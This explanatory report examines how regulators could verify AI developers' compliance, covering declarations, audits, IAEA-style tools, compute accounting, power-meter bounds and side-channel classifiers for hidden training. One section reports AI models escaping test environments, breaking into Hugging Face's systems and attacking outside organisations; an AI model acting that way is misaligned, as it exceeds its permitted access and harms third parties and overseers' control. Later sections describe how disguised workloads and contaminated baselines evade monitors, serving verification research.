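The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 2 per cent of developers are violating a rule on AI training, and an official notices something unusual about one developer. If a share *v* of violators and a share *c* of compliant developers would show the same sign, the probability that this developer is a violator becomes:

**P = 0.02v / (0.02v + 0.98c)**

First, suppose the sign is that the developer won't say how much computing it used, which no law requires it to publish. If 95 per cent of violators and 90 per cent of compliant developers withhold this figure, then *P* is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.882), or 2.1 per cent, so the official has learned almost nothing. The assumption that most compliant developers withhold the figure is realistic, since 11 of the 13 companies in the transparency index, or 85 per cent, did so.

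Suppose the sign is an unexplained gap in a declaration that the law requires, such as a missing risk assessment. If 40 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of compliant developers have such a gap, then among 5,000 developers, 40 of the 100 violators and 49 of the 4,900 compliant developers would have one. *P* therefore rises to 40/89, or 45 per cent. The official should investigate all 89, although more than half of them obeyed the rule on training. They may all have breached the separate duty to file a complete declaration, and the official can act on that without proving anything else.

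The second result depends heavily on how often compliant developers leave gaps. Many may misunderstand the forms when a law is new. If 5 per cent of compliant developers leave a gap, *P* falls to 14 per cent. Officials could lower this error rate by publishing clear instructions and letting developers correct honest mistakes, which would make the remaining gaps better evidence.

A complete declaration, however, offers little reassurance. With the original figures, 60 per cent of violators leave no gap, perhaps because they filed false information. A complete declaration would therefore lower the chance that a developer is a violator only from 2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. To lower that chance much further, officials would have to check whether the declaration is true.

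### The problem of thin declarations

Critics can object that this method rewards developers that declare very little, because a vague declaration is hard to contradict. For example, a developer that promises three weeks of outside testing breaks its promise if it allows only two, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost any amount as appropriate.

If officials simply counted errors in declarations, honest mistakes would make more open developers look worse. Suppose each statement independently has a 2 per cent chance of containing an innocent error. A developer that makes 50 checkable statements would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one error, compared with about 10 per cent for a developer that makes five.

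This is a serious weakness in SB 53, because the fine for breaking a framework depends partly on what the developer chose to put in it. The most direct remedy is to specify the content, and the law does require a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model evades oversight. But a company can cover all ten in very general language. The technical documentation under the EU Act is harder to keep vague where it must state a quantity, such as the amount of computing used in training.

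Officials can also require a developer to say when it has nothing to report, much as the IAEA asks states to write "nothing to declare". California does not require this for safety incidents, so if a developer files no reports in a year, the Office of Emergency Services can't tell whether there were no incidents or they went unreported. On some questions in the transparency index, a company can similarly earn a point by saying that it does not have the information and naming the company that does, such as the owner of the data centre it rents.

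Comparison with other developers can show whether an omission is normal. In the index, nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, so withholding the provider's name is less common than withholding the amount of computing. If 30 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant developers withheld a fact that most companies disclose, withholding it would raise the probability of a violation from 2 to about 6 per cent, enough to justify questioning the company but not accusing it. The comparison is useless if every company withholds the same thing, and companies may disclose only enough to avoid being the worst. The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid low rankings but have little to gain from high ones.

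Officials can also compare what a developer discloses with what it disclosed in the past. When AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training figures, a regulator could reasonably have asked why. Such a change is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as evidence of guilt, since the company might have had an innocent reason, such as new legal advice. If officials treated every such change as suspicious, developers would avoid publishing anything voluntarily because they could not safely stop.

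Requiring specific figures is the strongest of these remedies because it does not depend on what developers choose to disclose. But legislators have to know in advance which figures will matter, and in AI that can change within a year.

### Independent audits

An independent auditor could check a declaration without making the developer's secrets public, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The auditor could examine test results, interview staff and look at security records, then report whether the developer had followed its framework.

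New York's bill originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState. California only requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Under the EU's Code, developers of the most powerful models agree to let independent evaluators test those models, with some exceptions.

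In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The first is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The institute recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

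Accountants make a similar distinction. For limited assurance, they do fewer tests and report only that they found no sign of a material error. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to say that the accounts are right in all material respects. Levels like these would help readers of an AI audit tell a week of interviews from six months of testing. They would also let developers start with a level that existing methods can support.

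An auditor at the lower levels would still depend heavily on what the developer provided. An auditor who accepts the developer's test results takes the same risk as EY did with Wirecard's documents, and should at least rerun some of the tests on the developer's machines. Developers that choose and pay their auditors can also favour lenient ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the auditor and charging the developer.

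### Applying the IAEA's tools to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in the development of models and the computing they use. She considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start, and she describes three examples in detail. She leaves aside the debate over whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

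| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information about nuclear activities | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they have to | Developers publish summaries of their computing, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
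| Physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of all the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and stage of nuclear production, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then correct the tags and discard items they don't need, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. Krawec rates a version for AI verification highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

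Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it needs the companies' consent. She thinks they might agree in order to avoid stricter laws, and notes that they already publish system cards. She gives hardware lists a low rating because they would need a central authority with the power to demand them.

Her ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, and the easiest one, a database of public information, provides the weakest evidence. It can reveal a contradiction, such as a large chip order by a company that says it has no new data centre, but it can't show how the company used the chips. A list of hardware would be much closer to the opening inventory in a nuclear material balance, because inspectors could count the chips and calculate their computing capacity.

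The low rating may also be too pessimistic. Comparing countries would require an international body, but a national government could require such lists from data centres on its own territory without waiting for a treaty. Krawec more broadly recommends combining public information, voluntary reports and outside measurements, so that errors in each can be found by checking it against the others. The IAEA evaluates states this way, and doing the same for AI would make a false declaration harder to maintain, even if each source were incomplete.

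### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Security incidents are already testing the EU's new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A formal request is more useful to the Commission than a voluntary document because the Commission can fine a company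 for an incorrect or misleading answer.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. So far, the Commission has not found that either company broke the law or failed to cooperate.

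The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's scope. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

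The Commission's argument has some support in the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. The argument would be stronger for a model that was already on the EU market when the incident happened. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission will have little power over a stage of AI development that has already harmed outside organisations.

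The inquiries also show why developers may be tempted to declare little. OpenAI and Anthropic are facing questions about incidents that they disclosed themselves. A developer that kept a similar escape quiet might face none, unless the victim traced the attack or an employee reported it. The Commission can't ignore a serious incident merely because the developer admitted it, but it could fine a company that reports promptly much less than one that hides what happened. Under EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to confess can even escape a fine altogether.

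## Accounting for the computing capacity of a data centre

If a law required an AI developer to list all its chips and every large training run, inspectors could compare the two lists, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's stock with its books. The number of chips limits how much computing the developer could have done. Inspectors would subtract the declared work from that limit and check whether the remainder is enough for a prohibited training run.

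This method is compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as an argument that the operator of a data centre makes to inspectors. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) Baker and colleagues propose the same subtraction:

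**unaccounted-for computing = computing the chips did or could have done − declared computing that inspectors have verified**

The result resembles material unaccounted for (MUF), but with one difference. Plutonium that is really missing from a plant's stock must be somewhere, whereas the chip hours missing from a computing account may all have been idle. Idle hours leave no trace, so the gap shows only the maximum amount of undeclared work the chips could have done.

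### A month at one data centre

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Its capacity over a 30-day month is 10,000 × 30 × 24, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares work that accounts for 6.6 million of them, and inspectors verify the declaration. The remaining 600,000 chip-hours, about 8 per cent of the total, are unaccounted for.

To convert this gap into FLOPs, inspectors need to know how fast the chips work in practice, which is well below their maximum of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second. If each chip completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOPs per second, the gap is:

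**600,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs**

If the same gap appears every month, it adds up to just over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in a year, enough for a training run that would violate a ban on runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. One month's gap would be far too small for such a run, so inspectors have to keep a running total, as they do to detect slow losses of plutonium.

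Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. At that limit, the gap in the example would be large enough for a banned run after five weeks.

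Operators of larger data centres also have to account for a larger share of their capacity. To keep a year's unexplained computing below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, an operator with 10,000 chips has to account for about 92 per cent of their time, and one with 100,000 chips for more than 99 per cent. Operators of large reprocessing plants have the same difficulty in accounting for plutonium.

### Three ways to estimate use

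Inspectors can't read a chip's total work directly from an external instrument. Baker and colleagues note that chips may run at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their maximum speed, depending on the task and the engineers' skill. They compare three ways to address this problem.

| Method | What inspectors measure | How much declared work explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
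| Assume efficient operation | Hours in which chips were active | The hours the work would take on a well-run machine | An honest but slow operator appears to have spare hours |
| Estimate operations from power | Electricity the chips used | The declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones | The energy needed for one operation varies |
| Match physical patterns | Active hours, and how power or data flow changed during them | The hours whose pattern fits the verified work | Different tasks may produce similar patterns |

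In the example, the first method gives 6.6 million chip-hours if the operator declares 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> useful FLOPs and each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second. But if each chip achieved only 3.67 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the same work would have filled all 7.2 million chip-hours. An error of about 8 per cent in the assumed speed can therefore explain the entire gap.

Inspectors would assume a high speed, because a low one would give the operator credit for hours it did not need. This would disadvantage honest operators whose chips run more slowly. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use the best speed achievable in practice instead of the theoretical maximum, and help slow operators reach it. Governments may dislike helping a rival get more out of its chips, but the gain would be limited, since training runs commonly reach about half the theoretical maximum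 already.

An error in the assumed speed also recurs every month. Like the systematic error in sigma MUF, it does not shrink when inspectors add more months to the total.

Inspectors who use power readings do not need to guess how efficiently the operator works, but they must know how much energy each computing operation takes. The third method depends on how well electrical measurements can distinguish one kind of work from another.

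Inspectors can combine some of these methods. For example, if an operator found a way to work faster than inspectors had assumed, the change in its software might produce an unfamiliar pattern of power use. For training, though, the most cautious versions of the first two methods contradict each other. In one, inspectors assume that the operator trains as fast as possible, and in the other, that its chips never repeat a calculation, but repeating some calculations is often the fastest way to train.

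### Honest reasons for a gap

During training, chips need the intermediate results from a model's layers to work out how to adjust the model. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again when needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An inspector who compared the two figures would find a gap of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, even though the operator had trained only the declared model.

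Inspectors could ask the operator to state how much it recomputes and to stay within an agreed ratio. The strictest rule would forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so a strict ratio would reduce its efficiency much less.

Idle chips and failures also use up hours. In the example, the month might have gone like this:

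- 3 per cent of the chips were waiting for repair, which accounts for 216,000 chip-hours.
- The chips were idle between jobs for 2 per cent of the time, which accounts for 144,000.
- A fault stopped the main training run once a day, and all 10,000 chips lost half an hour's work each time, which accounts for 150,000.

These explanations cover 510,000 of the 600,000 chip-hours. The other 90,000 would be enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs a month, or 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> a year. The annual total would be well below a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> but above the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The weather could also affect a gap of this size. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example, a 1 per cent variation is equivalent to 72,000 chip-hours.

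Inspectors need evidence for each explanation, as an auditor does when a finance director explains an unexpected interest bill. Idle time is the easiest to confirm, because idle chips draw much less power. Inspectors can find the broken chips and check their serial numbers. For the interrupted training run, they can examine the checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save regularly so they can resume after a fault. Small experiments may be harder to document, especially if researchers run many and keep few records.

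Operators can also reduce the chip-hours they have to explain. Chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer text questions can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing the developer's code. If 400,000 of the 600,000 unexplained chip-hours came from such groups, only 200,000 could have gone to a large training run.

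Limiting connection speeds is one of the more practical ideas, since it needs no new chips. But it works only if large training runs continue to need fast connections, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Slow connections could also interfere with permitted services that handle images or video.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

The account is useful only if the declared work really took place. Inspectors can check this by repeating a small part of it.

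For a training run, the developer would provide its checkpoints and the data, code and settings used between them. Inspectors would choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and see whether it produced the later one. For inference, they would choose user requests at random and check that the declared model produced the recorded answers.

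Suppose a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs has 1,000 such segments and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Re-running about 45 segments gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false segment, according to the formula nuclear inspectors use for sealed cans. This would take 1,000 chips about 13 days at the speed in the example. If only 10 segments are false, inspectors need to re-run about 206 for the same chance, which would take the same chips two months.

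To re-run part of a developer's computation, inspectors need material that includes the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the chips, while the developer would control what left the building and might release only a verdict on whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order" and estimate that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop.

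Even an honestly declared run may not give exactly the same results when repeated, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer rounds to the nearest 10 after every addition. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, which rounds to 10, and the total is 1,010. Chips round far more finely than this, but they perform a vast number of additions and may not do them in the same order each time.

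Baker and colleagues think that operators could make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple changes, such as recording the random numbers a model uses and calculating with whole numbers. For training, inspectors may have to accept small differences and set a threshold, as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. In some early experiments, the differences between honest runs were small compared with the discrepancies caused by a false record.

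A successful re-run shows that the declared data and code produce the declared result. Inspectors also have to rule out the possibility that the developer constructed the record without doing all the work. They could require training to start from random values and use the data in a random order, without letting the developer choose either. They could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training examples. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on such tests have been limited. A random order also doesn't suit forms of reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own training examples as it learns. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now an important part of training developers' best models.

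Inspectors should check for duplicate entries too. If the same piece of work appears twice in the register, a re-run will confirm both entries, even if the chips did the work only once.

For inference, the main obstacle may be privacy. Inspectors can't repeat a request that the company has deleted, and some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample for a few days, or letting large customers store their own requests. They estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data.

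### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter appeals to inspectors because every operation uses energy and the meter can sit outside any equipment that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most undeclared computing that a power reading cannot rule out. They express this amount as a share of the machine's declared capacity, which is the most work the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. (Chips usually work faster with numbers that have fewer digits.) They assume that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the declared work actually ran.

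Uncertainty remains because the same amount of energy can correspond to different amounts of work. Two limits apply, and the bound is the smaller of them:

**energy limit = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation**

**time limit = free machine time × speed of undeclared work relative to declared work**

Overhead is the electricity a machine uses for anything other than calculation, such as cooling. As declared work increases, the energy limit rises because more work has uncertain energy use, and the time limit falls because the machine has less free time.

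Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. One operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all the number formats they tested. The energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules within the 16-bit format they chose for the declared work, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. They estimated the overhead at between 60 and 101 watts, and took 0.51 picojoules as the lowest energy for an undeclared operation.

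The uncertainty is greatest when declared work uses about 42 per cent of capacity. The uncertain energy of that work then contributes 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or 0.90, and the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The time limit gives the same figure (0.58 × 2), because 58 per cent of the time is free and the chip's fastest format doubles its speed.

A bound of 1.16 means that inspectors using the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The real uncertainty may be smaller, since the calculation combines extreme values that might never occur together. But the researchers produced pairs of runs that used the same energy even though one did extra work equal to as much as 41 per cent of capacity. The worst case for their set-up is therefore between 41 and 116 per cent, and even the lower figure is much too large for a reliable inspection.

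Inspectors can reduce the bound if they know more or can justify further assumptions. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest undeclared share the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy use of the declared work, from re-executing it | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work would use at least as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations the researchers tested | 0.071 |
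| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the possible overhead | 0.059 |

Re-execution improves the bound only if the chip's clock speed, which affects its energy use, is known. Otherwise the bound stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use. They also had to assume that the inspectors' chips and the operator's would use nearly the same energy for the same work. Their A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, but with chips from different makers the bound after re-execution might be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

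The reduction to 0.071 relies on an assumption about the undeclared work. Inspectors cannot confirm that assumption with a meter, so they should treat 0.059 as the result for a favourable case. Most of the remaining uncertainty in that case comes from overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of overhead would lower the bound to 0.030.

Even 0.059 is large at the scale of a data centre. If it applied to all 10,000 chips in the earlier example, each with a maximum speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second, the meter could not rule out about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs a month. That is nearly twice the gap of 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> that inspectors were trying to explain. This comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips of one model and give no bound for a whole facility.

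The figures could also be too low for real inspections. The energy readings came from a counter on the chip. An external meter would also register cooling and power supply losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain. The clock speed could not be controlled, so the energy needed for an operation may vary more than the measurements show. For now, a power meter is more useful for showing when chips were active than how much work they did.

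### Finding chips that are not on the list

Even an accurate account of one data centre would not reveal a second one that the developer had left off its list. The coffee importer's undeclared warehouse presented the same problem. Inspectors need an inventory of chips that does not depend entirely on what each operator declares.

Chips can carry unique identification numbers, so inspectors can count them like fuel assemblies and expect the count to match the records exactly. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips and start physical counts in less than a year. Inspectors would check a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras could help show that no chips had been removed between visits.

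Inspectors could then draw up a balance of chips for a whole country. Suppose its factories and importers have supplied 500,000 chips. Data centres declare 480,000, warehouses hold 12,000, and recyclers have destroyed 5,000. The 3,000 unaccounted for are 0.6 per cent of the supply, but in a year they could perform about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> useful FLOPs. A small clerical error could therefore look like a serious violation, and inspectors would have to trace the missing chips individually.

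Production records are the best starting point for such a balance. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch nearly all new production. They would have to check each plant's capacity and stock as well as its records, because a plant could leave some of its output unrecorded.

These records would be much less complete for chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where existing chips are. Older chips will make up a smaller share of the world's computing capacity as faster ones replace them, but many could remain useful for years.

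Sales records can show where chips went after they left the factory. Inspectors can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's, as the IAEA does with uranium shipments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that sellers also check who their customers are, and that someone confirm the chips' location after the sale. Such records help inspectors decide where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own. A seller and a buyer who cooperate in a fraud can produce matching documents, as the Wirecard case showed, so inspectors still have to see the chips.

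They also have to decide how large a group of chips they can ignore. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, the level at which the treaty would ban training. But the treaty would also require approval for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, which 16 chips could reach in 18 days. The limit on chips would therefore support the ban much better than it would the approval rule.

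Satellite images can help inspectors find large data centres, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines. The images are less helpful for finding smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They also calculate that around 500 existing data centres have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. An image is unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and it may even be hard to tell a data centre from another industrial building.

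This will become harder as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for three years, the same work would need only about 1.5 megawatts. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking the chips, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

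An image can still give inspectors a reason to visit. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors ask to see a suspected site. They could also compare a declared data centre with its plans while it is being built to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it even if cameras miss it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know what a data centre is used for.

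## Recognising undeclared work from electrical measurements

Power readings give only a loose limit on how much undeclared work a chip has done, but moment-to-moment changes in the chip's power use can show what kind of work it is doing. During training, a chip repeatedly runs examples through the model, works out how to adjust the model and then updates it. Inference needs only the first of these steps, so it produces a different pattern of power use.

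Inspectors can use such readings to check either whether work is prohibited training or whether it is the declared work. To recognise training, they record many kinds of permitted and prohibited work, label each recording, and fit a classifier, which is a program that sorts new readings into the same groups. To recognise declared work, they need only recordings of that work. They fit a one-class model, which scores how much a new reading differs from those recordings, and investigate any reading that scores too high.

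Only the one-class model relies on a declared baseline. Scher and Thiergart proposed it because they expected a well-resourced state to fool an ordinary classifier with modest effort. Hidden work can get past a one-class model only if it looks like a particular declared job, which is harder than not looking like training.

### Classifiers that look for training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that power one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered training and inference with 17 models, and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers or idling. For each recording they calculated 30 features, including how much of the signal was in each frequency band and how regularly the current rose and fell.

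Gargiulo and Kulp used two random forests, one to separate AI work from everything else and another to separate training from inference. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts a recording with a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and the trees then vote. Together the two forests were right 97 per cent of the time on models they had not been fitted to. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's current during the weight update, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

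Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own counters instead, recording nine measurements, from temperature to memory use, at one-second intervals. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also did well on types of chip that were not used to fit it. But the operator's software reads these counters and could report false values, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware. An outside probe avoids that problem, but inspectors must enter the building to install and protect it.

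Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the readings from non-training work as training. If that rate applied to every half-minute of such work, a single chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

Both teams also disguised training as other work. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier with examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When they left out the hardest disguises, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 per cent of training under three disguises it had no examples of, but only 48 to 88 per cent under a fourth. An extra test for the dip in current raised that to at least 98 per cent. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Still, inspectors who use a classifier depend partly on anticipating the right disguises.

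### Fitting a model to declared work alone

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the one-class approach on an H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The 23.4 hours of current recordings covered three kinds of declared work: reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. They also covered undisguised training, training under five kinds of disguise, and some computing unrelated to AI.

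The monitor worked like this:

1. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest divided the declared windows again and again at random values of randomly chosen features. A window unlike the others tends to end up alone after only a few divisions, which gives it a high score.
3. Kimpson set the threshold with separate recordings of declared work, at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded.
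4. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

The last rule prevents many false alarms. If each window of honest work had an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, three or more in a group of five would exceed it only about once in 860 groups. The real benefit is smaller because the monitor took a new window every second, and neighbouring windows overlapped and so were not independent.

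Kimpson fitted the model without any examples of prohibited training, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained such training, including disguised training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

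The false alarm figure is less reassuring than it looks. The chip was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of those 8.8 hours, and a commercial data centre would want its chips to be busy. The monitor raised no alarm in the 28.5 minutes, or 0.475 hours, when the chip was generating answers. But if the true rate were *r* false alarms an hour, the chance of seeing none in that time would be:

**P(no alarms) = e<sup>−0.475r</sup>**

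This falls below 5 per cent only when *r* is above 6.3, so the test can't rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. The test also included no prompt reading.

The detection figures also need some qualification. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, so the median delay comes from the others. Kimpson still counted the 47 as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. All 188 used the same kind of disguise, which did not adapt to the monitor. The margin was also thin, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the disguised run closest to declared work. With a different sample of the same calibration recordings, the threshold could have been as high as 0.641.

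For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled recordings from the same chip. The classifier also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of answering. That is too short to show that the one-class model is better.

The results differed more when Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the pair's original recordings and applied them to the new ones. The version fitted with disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version fitted without them made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the three runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, and Kimpson's version reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. But inspectors using a classifier developed elsewhere would face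 the same uncertainty.

### Mistakes in the reference recording

The one-class model depends on its reference recording, the measurements of declared work that inspectors take in advance. Kimpson used one part of the recording to fit the model and another to set the threshold, then tested what happens when either part is wrong.

| What the reference recording contained | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
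|---|---|---|
| All the declared work | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Only the generation of answers | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generation of answers, plus idle time in the threshold part only | All 188 missed | None |

If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, the monitor usually flags it as undeclared and stays in alarm. The monitor is then useless, but inspectors will at least notice that something is wrong.

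The last row of the table shows a more dangerous failure. The model was fitted only to the generation of answers, so it gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below the threshold, and the monitor raised no alarm, just as it would for an honest operator. No one had to manipulate the threshold to cause this.

An operator could also deliberately weaken the monitor by training while inspectors record the baseline. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the reference windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5 per cent of them, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs. Training in the part of the recording used to fit the model can have a similar effect, because the model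 then treats it as normal. In either case, inspectors would be comparing the operator's hidden work with a baseline that already includes such work, much as in circular auditing.

Inspectors have to witness the recording of the electrical baseline and make sure that only declared work is running. Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors temporary access to the code, and suggest that they might live on site with little outside contact until the secrets they have seen are out of date. Even then, inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code the chips are running. Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the inspectors' own hardware. This makes it much harder for undeclared work to contaminate the baseline, but the recorded patterns then have to hold on the operator's chips. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template,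 where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead.

Recordings should also cover several sessions. A reference made from about four minutes of answer generation flagged 11 per cent of windows from the rest of the same run and 29 per cent of windows from other days. Kimpson's full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of answer generation, though some of the 850 came from runs that were also in the reference.

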